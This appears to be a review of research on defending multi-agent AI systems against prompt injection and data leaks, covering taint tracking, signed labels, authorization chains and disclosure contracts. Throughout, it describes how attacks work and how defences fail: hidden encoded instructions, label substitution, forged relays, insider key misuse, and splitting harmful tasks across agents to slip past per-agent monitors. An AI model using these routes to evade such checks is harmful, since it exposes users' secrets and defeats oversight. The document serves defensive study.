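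The same paragraph in the plain body of the email would pass, unless the developer had added the mailbox to the list of decoding tools. The published rule initially labels text as untrusted only when a decoding tool produces it, and treats every other tool as trusted by default. Microsoft's Agent Framework has the same weakness with unlabelled tools. When Yocam and colleagues tested this dependence on the list, an attack through a decoder missing from the list leaked the secrets, and adding a harmless tool to the list blocked a legitimate call.

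### Tests of signatures and ledger

The researchers combined the three hiding places with eight ways of writing the instruction, such as innocent wording, look-alike letters and Base64 encoding, to make 24 attacks. All 24 succeeded against the undefended system. A keyword scanner and a scanner for suspicious patterns each missed 15 (62.5%) because they caught only three of the eight ways of writing. The new system stopped all 24, and so did a simple taint tracker with unsigned labels.

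These 24 attacks are close to a single test for the two systems that track origin, because neither reads the text and rewording an attack can't change the result. Their rule guarantees a 0% rate whenever the labels are correct. The 100% for the undefended system is hard to interpret. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model that would be unlikely to obey every disguised instruction. The researchers also postponed measuring how the hidden text affects summaries, because that requires running the model. The test system may therefore have carried out any instruction it decoded, whether or not a model would have obeyed it.

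Their ablation is more informative. It removed one component at a time and used three attacks. In the ordinary attack, agents honestly relay the decoded instruction. In label substitution, a compromised agent hides the untrusted text that led to the call and attaches a genuine trusted label from something unrelated, such as a configuration file. In the forged relay, an agent outside the company's control changes "untrusted" to "trusted" before the message reaches a remote system that cannot access the ledger.

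| Version of the system | Ordinary attack | Label substitution | Forged relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Without untrusted labels on decoded text | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Without signatures | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Without the ledger and taint sets | Blocked | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Without checks at critical tools | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

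The signature cannot stop substitution, because the attached label is genuine. It correctly shows that the configuration file is trusted, but the file had nothing to do with the agent's decision to export the secrets. The ledger stops the call because the decoded instruction is still in the context's taint set, whichever label the agent presents. A remote system that cannot consult the ledger must rely on the signature alone.

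No test combined a captured relay with a remote system that lacks the ledger. If the relay attached a genuine trusted label to a request for such a system, the signature would be valid and no taint set would contradict the label. Judging by the ablation, the attack should succeed. The signed record also has no expiry date or intended recipient, so an agent could keep a trusted label and reuse it. Yocam and colleagues limit their guarantee to systems in which the layer handles every message and tool call. This excludes remote systems without the ledger, which are the normal case when agents belong to different companies.

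The signatures protect a label from alteration in transit. In further tests, a genuine untrusted label remained valid after one, three, five and ten honest relays, and the checks blocked the call when a relay rewrote the text, forged the label or removed it. The checks catch removal only because the receiver treats a missing label as a reason to block. If a receiver accepted unlabelled messages for compatibility, an attacker could bypass the checks by deleting the label.

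### Cost and legitimate use

Signing a record and checking it once take about 17 microseconds together, or 0.16% of the 11 milliseconds that a typical decoding call took. For the complete check, the layer must also follow the chain of inputs, which takes about 7 microseconds for each earlier record, or 0.07 milliseconds for a chain of ten and 6.6 milliseconds for a chain of a thousand. A model usually takes far longer to write its answer, so the delay is unlikely to discourage developers.

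The more serious drawback is that the layer can block legitimate work. One of the three legitimate tasks in the tests was to pay an invoice whose number came from a scanned image. The layer blocked the payment because the tool that reads text from images is a decoding tool, so the system completed two of the three tasks (67%). Yocam and colleagues then added a promotion step, a form of endorsement in which a person or a policy marks one result as trusted and the layer logs the decision. With this step, the system completed all three tasks, and the layer still blocked an attack that nobody had approved.

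Three tasks show that promotion works, but they are too few to show how often an office would need it. Each label covers a whole tool result, so an approver can't promote only part of one. If a scanned invoice contains both the number and a hidden instruction, the approver has to clear both or neither. A safer design would first extract the number in a fixed format, as the quarantined model in FIDES can do, and promote only that.

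### Messages outside the layer

Yocam and colleagues also tested whether taint crosses from one agent's context to another's. When the layer carried the message, it tainted the second agent's context and blocked that agent's critical call. When the first agent reworded the instruction and sent it through a channel the layer didn't handle, the new text had no label and no link to the original, so the signature didn't help. Their guarantee doesn't cover this case.

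They present this as a deployment error, arguing that a fully mediated system has no such channel. But agents can communicate through anything that one can write and another can read, such as a shared folder, a calendar entry or a ticket. OpenAI's agents did so through a service for downloading software packages. To cover these routes, a developer has to put the layer in front of every tool that stores text and control the network so that agents cannot reach the tools directly. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents SAMOS, which takes the first of these steps for MCP with a gateway that intercepts every tool call and enforces information-flow policies. SAMOS would not check an A2A message that bypassed the gateway.

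The paper is less clear about text that is reworded but stays inside the layer, such as the reader's summaries. It describes mediated messages as carrying the taint of their sources, but it lists rewording by the model as a limitation. As future work, it suggests that the layer could taint everything an agent writes once the agent's context is tainted. This is the join rule, and it has the same problem of label creep. A scaffold for the example company would need this rule from the start, because the reader always rewrites an email before forwarding it.

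As with FIDES, a hidden instruction can still distort the summary an employee reads. The test was also small, with one logo and one small model. The same researchers built the attack, the defence and the simple taint tracker used for comparison. They released their code, so others can try attacks the designers didn't think of.

### Authority over several hops

A label records what influenced a message. Showing who authorised the task requires separate evidence, which A2A doesn't carry across hops either. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) added this evidence to A2A without changing the protocol's core and tested the result on an invented health-insurance claim.

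In one system for insurance claims, a client agent starts the claim, a patient's agent records what it authorises, a hospital's agent checks the treatment, and an insurer's agent decides on the payment. The patient's authorisation includes the maximum amount, beneficiary, treatment, insurance coverage and permitted action. Each request to the insurer's agent carries two kinds of proof.

One proof concerns the immediate caller. The hospital's agent signs its request with a private key that no other agent has, and the signature covers the sender, the receiver, the text and the important metadata. The other proof concerns the inherited authority. It contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the authorisation, the expected path through the agents and an expiry time, protected by an HMAC. Each proof also has its own one-time number, so an attacker can't reuse an old request or hide an old authorisation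 in a new request.

The insurer's agent runs all the checks before its own software acts on the claim, and any failure stops the request. Donno and colleagues tried 15 kinds of tampering, including a changed amount, a false sender, a replaced destination and a reused authorisation, and the system rejected 14 of them.

The exception was a test of the path check alone, in which they added permission to approve the reimbursement to what the patient's agent had granted the hospital's agent. The check confirmed that the right agents appeared in the right order, but not that each agent passed on only permissions it had received. Safe delegation would also require

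scopeᵢ₊₁ ⊆ scopeᵢ,

meaning that the permissions at each hop are a subset of those at the hop before. An outsider couldn't have used this gap directly, because changing the permissions in a real request would have broken the HMAC.

An insider with the shared key could tamper with the authority evidence. In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent held the key that all the components used to create and check this evidence. It raised the maximum amount from €120 to €9,000, computed a new hash and HMAC, and signed the request with its own key. The insurer's agent accepted the claim, and every cryptographic check passed. A valid HMAC shows only that someone with the key wrote the evidence, and both the patient's agent and the hospital's agent had the key.

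Yocam and colleagues suggest protecting labels with either a shared key or public-key signatures when tools run on several machines. With a shared key, any machine that can check a label can also create a valid label marked "trusted". With public-key signatures, only the holder of the private key can sign, and everyone else can only verify. Scaffolds at different companies therefore need public-key signatures, and each needs a list of the signers it trusts. To pass authority along a chain of agents, Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's signature throughout or using credentials that an intermediary can restrict but not extend.

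The complete system added a median of 5.1 milliseconds of local processing and increased the data in a request from 513 to 3,870 bytes. The measurements exclude network delays, and the researchers fixed the path through the four agents in advance. They repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the system rejected all 500. The checks are deterministic, so the repetitions provide little evidence about other kinds of attacks.

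Proof of authority and a record of influence can lead to different decisions about the same request. In the example company, the planner might ask the sender to email the customer list to the outsider.

| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent this request? | The caller's credential or signature | The planner |
| Who authorised the task? | The signed chain of delegation | The employee, who asked the agents to deal with urgent mail |
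| What influenced the request? | The ledger and taint set | An outsider's email |

The first two answers are correct and give no reason to refuse. The chain of delegation would stop the email only if the employee had set a narrow limit, such as replying to existing customers about their own invoices. A request to deal with urgent mail sets almost no limit. The taint set identifies the outsider's influence even if nobody foresaw the attack. In the insurance experiment, the taint set might contain nothing untrusted, because the hospital's agent changed the amount itself. Only a signature from the patient's agent over the original €120 would reveal the change.

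## Information-flow policies for a whole group of agents

Labels and signatures on single messages miss some harms that take several agents to carry out. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to read a server's login configuration, extract the access token and email it to an outside address. A planner splits this among three agents. One reads a configuration file, a second rewrites some text, and a third sends an email. Each job is routine, so a monitor that inspects one agent at a time is unlikely to flag any of them.

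A confidentiality label that stayed with the token would reveal the connection, but labels help less when the pieces are harmless on their own. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes tests in which one agent has a table linking ID numbers to names and another has a table linking ID numbers to products. Anyone who questions both agents can work out who bought what, though neither agent has that information. The join rule doesn't prevent this, because the join of two public labels is public. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proves a related result, that even if each agent's output reveals only a limited amount about that agent's secrets, a chain of agents can leak considerably more.

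### How SafeFlow follows a workflow

SafeFlow evaluates a whole workflow before any irreversible action takes effect. (An earlier protocol, *SAFEFLOW* (2025), is a different system based on the classical lattice rules.) Dai and colleagues assume the attacker works through text, either in the request or in content an agent retrieves, and can't alter the models or the software. SafeFlow uses seven labels.

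| Role | Labels |
|---|---|
| Protected source | Reading sensitive data; using credentials |
| Sink | Sending data outside; running a privileged command; running code; destroying or overwriting data |
| Control | Input to a part that directs other agents, such as the planner |

These labels mostly describe what the data is or what an action does, not who wrote the text. SafeFlow applies the labels in six steps, three of which a language model carries out.

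| Step | What happens | Carried out by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Annotation | The request gets its first labels. | A language model, helped by keyword patterns and a list of what each tool can do |
| 2. Planning | The request becomes a set of subtasks for different agents. | A language model |
| 3. Propagation | The subtasks, messages and tool events become a graph, and labels spread along its links. | Fixed rules |
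| 4. Reconstruction | Each point in the graph gets a short record of what the agent is doing there, with evidence. | A language model filling in a fixed form |
| 5. Holding back | Reversible actions run, and irreversible ones wait. | Fixed rules |
| 6. Final check | The waiting actions run or SafeFlow discards them. | Fixed rules |

Links for delegation, messages, rewriting and summaries copy every label forward, so the second agent can't remove the "credentials" label by rewording the token. When the third agent prepares its email, the mail tool adds the label for sending data outside. The final check finds a path from a protected source to an outgoing message, and the rules forbid such paths. This check runs after the first two agents have finished but before the email is sent.

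The rules also forbid untrusted content from reaching the planner or anything else that directs the agents. Every other waiting action needs evidence that the task requires it and that its target is authorised. The models can supply evidence, but they can't clear a label or release an action.

The fixed rules use some records that models write. If the annotating model doesn't recognise that a file contains credentials, the rules may have no protected source to connect to the email. FIDES avoids this problem when a tool's own code labels its data. SafeFlow also depends on mediation, but it holds back any visible action that it can't classify.

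### What the SafeFlow tests measured

Dai and colleagues took 110 harmful cases from each of four benchmarks: Agent Security Bench for prompt injection, AgentHarm for unsafe use of tools, RedCode for risky code and SafeArena for harmful tasks on websites. They used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for the parts of the defence that need a language model.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, SafeFlow | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, SafeFlow | False positives, SafeFlow |
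|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 71.8% | 11.8% | 96.5% | 92.4% | 4.6% |
| AgentHarm | 62.7% | 12.7% | 94.8% | 90.1% | 6.1% |
| RedCode | 68.2% | 9.1% | 93.6% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| SafeArena | 74.5% | 17.3% | 95.2% | 90.8% | 5.6% |
| Average | 69.3% | 12.7% | 95.0% | 90.6% | 5.9% |

The best of three competing defences, GuardAgent, allowed 27.5% of attacks and completed fewer harmless tasks than SafeFlow. Dai and colleagues also disguised the harmful requests with four published jailbreak methods, which rewrite a request to get past a model's refusals. These attacks succeeded 19.1% to 32.3% of the time with SafeFlow, compared with 74.1% to 85.5% without a defence. Attacks designed to hide labels, split the work further or disguise the tools succeeded 20.9% to 24.5% of the time. The paper reports no tests with a search attack that learns from each failure.

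When the attack split the work further, SafeFlow found 85.9% of the forbidden paths, but 20.9% of the attacks succeeded. If both figures cover the same attacks, about 7% of them succeeded even though SafeFlow had found the path. Some harmful actions may therefore have met the conditions for release.

Dai and colleagues also sorted the cases by whether one agent's view was enough to recognise the harm. The results are averages over the four benchmarks.

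| Defence | Attacks that succeed, harm visible to one agent | Attacks that succeed, harm split across agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 72% |
| GuardAgent | 25% | 30% |
| SafeFlow | 11% | 14% |

GuardAgent examines only the prompt and the pending action. If such checks could not detect split harms, GuardAgent should have done far worse in the second column, but its rate rose by about as much as the rate without any defence. Much of SafeFlow's lead probably comes from something simpler than its view of the whole workflow, such as delaying irreversible actions until there is evidence that the task needs them.

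The ablations give clearer support for tracking across agents. Attack success rose from 12.4% to 25.4% when the reconstructing model received only local evidence, and to 22.8% when only three of the seven labels could pass between agents. Removing both planning and propagation hurt results most on every benchmark. The choice of labels also mattered. Attacks succeeded 22.1% of the time under a four-label policy and 8.9% under a 14-label policy, but the larger policy raised false positives to 7.4%. One of the added labels covers combinations of individually permitted facts, like the tables of names and products.

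SafeFlow added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. It added 2.4 calls and 4.3 seconds to workflows that it released, which may be closer to the overhead for ordinary work. The workflow graphs had 3 to 10 nodes, so the overhead for larger groups of agents is unknown.

These results don't measure how far an infection spreads. Many of the cases are harmful requests, such as a user asking for dangerous code, and each attack counts once, no matter how many agents it passes through. SafeFlow holds back irreversible actions but not ordinary messages between agents, so in the example company the outsider's paragraph could reach all three agents before the final check. A reply that carried the paragraph but no secret would have no path from a protected source, so the rules might release it to an authorised customer.

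### Four defences for a six-agent system

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) puts more emphasis on the links between agents. Paul and Nandy built a system for analysing financial documents in which an orchestrator assigns work to five specialist agents. They wrote 50 attack texts for each of 14 kinds of attack, and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role. They ran every kind on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest of the three success rates.

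| Route of the attack | Kinds of attack | Success with written rules only | Success with all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

The defences work at different points:

- Each message carries a signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it. The receiver sets unsigned messages aside.
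- A filter at each agent's boundary checks the format and length of messages and uses a small classifier to look for instructions.
- An API gateway, which handles requests to the tools, limits each agent to the tools for its role.
- A monitoring agent compares message traffic with the expected pattern.

Only the tool limits give a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The gateway blocks calls to forbidden tools even if an attacker fully controls the agent. But an infected agent can still misuse its permitted tools, as the sender in the example company does.

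The figures for signatures are hard to reconcile with the design. Paul and Nandy report that signing alone lowered the success rate of attacks on messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%. One of the four attacks in that group, which succeeded 28% of the time, floods the receiver with text until its instructions drop out of the context. They don't list it among the attacks that signing prevents, and if signing left its success rate unchanged, the average for the group could not fall below 7%. A captured agent could also sign a message with a valid key, as the hospital's agent did in the insurance experiment. Paul and Nandy may have tested unsigned text inserted into the channel, which is easier to stop.

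The paper's headline result is a fall from 31.2% to 4.2%. However, its rates for the four groups average 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks. The gap is small compared with the overall improvement, but it is another reason to treat the figures as approximate.

Paul and Nandy measured attack success, the classifier's false-positive rate (2.3%) and the delay for a 15-message workflow (225 milliseconds). They didn't measure how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed or how far an infection spread, and their evidence of self-replication came from Lee and Tiwari. Their attack texts stayed fixed during the tests. The record of contributors remains largely a proposal as an information-flow control, because the paper gives no rule for blocking an action when the record includes an untrusted source.

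### Disclosure for a stated purpose

Groups of agents also need rules about how much one agent may tell another. Mahapatra (2026), in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, tested labels that only the model reads. A model received a customer record and decided whether to send a message to a remote agent. The record had a heading marking it confidential, a heading marking it fit to share, or no heading. The host's policy forbade sending sensitive content without authorisation.

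Claude Sonnet 5 copied private details into the message in 1 of 40 trials with the confidential heading, 5 of 40 with no heading and 37 of 40 with the sharing heading. Three versions of GPT-5.6 copied no private details without a heading, but two of them copied some in 5 and 10 of 40 trials with the sharing heading. Leaks without a heading were too rare to show whether the confidential heading reduces them. Following a correct sharing heading is reasonable, but an attacker who could add one to a record could probably use it to extract data.

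Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead enforce limits on disclosure in code, with a system called Minimum-Necessary Communication (*MNC*). In their example, one agent knows why a user is unavailable at certain times, and another has to schedule a meeting. The second agent needs only one free time slot. Removing words such as "medical" from a full explanation isn't enough, because the pattern of appointments can reveal the reason.

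Each disclosure has a contract:

c = (p, r, F, ℓ, φ, μ).

Here *p* is the purpose, *r* is the recipient, *F* is the set of permitted fields, ℓ is the lifetime, φ lists the places that may receive the information next, and μ states whether an agent may save it to memory. For the meeting, the contract permits sharing only a chosen slot and whether it is feasible, for one turn, and forbids forwarding or saving either.

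The application prepares several possible messages, from a full explanation to a bare confirmation. MNC rejects any that break the contract or don't contain enough for the task, then picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. Ordinary code, called a reference monitor, checks the contract when an agent sends, forwards, logs, saves or retrieves the information. Anything derived from the message inherits the contract and can only tighten it:

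F′ ⊆ F, φ′ ⊆ φ, ℓ′ ≤ ℓ, μ′ ≤ μ.

Xu and colleagues tested this on MAGPIE, a benchmark for cooperation with private information, using three small open models with 200 scenarios each. Attackers tried to infer the private fact from the agents' messages, tool calls, logs and memory. The third column shows how much more accurate they were than when they saw only the public result. The last column comes from a separate test of forbidden forwarding, logging, saving and late retrieval.

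| Method | Tasks completed | Attacker's extra accuracy | Forbidden reuse that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 37.3% | 32.6 points | 97.6% |
| Rewrite the message to remove private details | 32.5% | 6.3 points | 99.9% |
| Always send a short receipt | 52.8% | 3.5 points | 95.4% |
| MNC | 56.7% | 3.5 points | 0.4% |
| MNC with a limit on total disclosure | 47.3% | 2.6 points | 0.4% |

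The short receipt leaked as little as MNC, so most of the first gain in privacy comes from sending less. The contract adds control over what happens to the message afterwards. The 0.4% figure depends on every operation passing through the monitor, so it mainly shows that the code enforces the contract on the operations it monitors. The limit on total disclosure addresses leaks that build up over many small answers, but it lowers task completion by about nine points.

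Some tasks need the private facts themselves. In 400 harder cases, including tasks of this kind, MNC completed 68.4%, compared with 86.5% for full sharing. Sending the difficult part to a trusted broker raised MNC's rate to 80.4%, but MNC had to use the broker in 41.6% of cases.

The developer also has to write the contracts, the possible messages and the test of what a task needs, so "minimum" means the least revealing message the developer has listed. Xu and colleagues compared MNC with simplified stand-ins for label systems and don't claim it outperforms FIDES. *ArguShield* (2026) applies a similar principle to a single agent, checking whether each value in a tool call is necessary for the task and appropriate for that tool.

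### One label for each agent

A simpler policy gives each agent one label and applies the join rule to the agent as a whole. *L3M* (2026) describes a scaffold that does this for every message, so a limit holds however the agents are connected. Zha and Wang justify this caution by arguing that no general procedure can decide whether a text influenced a model's later choices.

*AgentKernel* (2026) concludes that one label for a whole session is sound but impractical for interactive agents. A separate label for each memory is more useful, but an attacker who obscures where a memory came from can make the scaffold give it too low a label.

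A group's layout affects how fast label creep spreads. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without language models in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Each task had 20 tool calls, some of which returned sensitive data, and nothing could lower an agent's label. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that brought in sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label. This measure is rough because a real policy would still allow many of those calls.

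Groups did best when agents could message one another directly. When all messages went through an orchestrator, it took on the labels of everything it relayed and passed them on. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, this raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points over direct communication. Putting the sensitive tools in a few dedicated agents or spreading the work over more agents reduced the loss.

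Direct links take more work to monitor because their number grows quickly with group size. A fully connected group of 5 agents has 10 links, and a group of 20 has 190. Gregory and colleagues found that even the ideal layout for each task left substantial label creep, so they concluded that layout design alone can't replace declassification.

### Agents run by other companies

A company can't follow labels inside another company's agent. NeuroTaint, the log-searching system from Cai and colleagues, needs a record of the agent's tool calls, which the other company need not provide. The other agent may not track labels at all. Kim and colleagues checked six open-source agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found no information-flow control in any of them.

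The company can still treat the outside agent as one box with one label. Its own scaffold records every message it sends to that agent. It then labels each reply

label(reply) = ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ(m₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(mₖ),

where ℓ₀ is the default label for that outside agent, usually untrusted, and m₁ to mₖ are all the messages the company has sent it. This assumes that the agent remembers everything and may repeat any of it.

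Suppose the example company's planner sends a supplier's agent one invoice and asks for a delivery date.

| What the supplier's agent does | What the company's scaffold can do |
|---|---|
| Asks for the customer list | Refuse, because the supplier isn't a permitted reader |
| Hides an instruction in its reply | Label the reply untrusted, so it can't trigger a protected tool |
| Repeats the invoice in a later reply | Keep the invoice's restrictions on that reply |
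| Passes the invoice to a third company | Nothing |
| Gives a false delivery date | Nothing, unless the company has another record to check |

The guarantee therefore applies to the company's own agents and tools. Data the company never sent can't leak through the supplier's agent, and untrusted replies can't trigger actions that require trusted data, whatever model the supplier uses. The supplier doesn't have to cooperate, but the company must mediate every channel to the supplier's agent.

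The restrictions on the invoice can disappear if the third company's agent later sends the details back to the example company, because the scaffold would treat them as new text from a different source. To prevent this, the company must give the same label to all outside agents that might communicate with one another. On the open internet that could be nearly all of them, so a secret sent to one would restrict the replies from all the others.

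Shared rules could allow finer labels. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's government, distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents under an agreement between several organisations, and agents in open environments with no central authority. It assigns taint tracing between organisations to the shared infrastructure because no participant can see the whole path. The operator of a shared message service could attach labels and keep them attached as messages move between companies, but it would still need the coarse rule for whatever happens inside each agent.

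Reid and colleagues also suggest that the shared infrastructure enforce a fixed format for each type of message. The supplier's agent could then return only an order number and a date, which leaves little room for hidden text. The companies would still have to agree on what the date means, since one might record when goods leave the warehouse and the other when they arrive.
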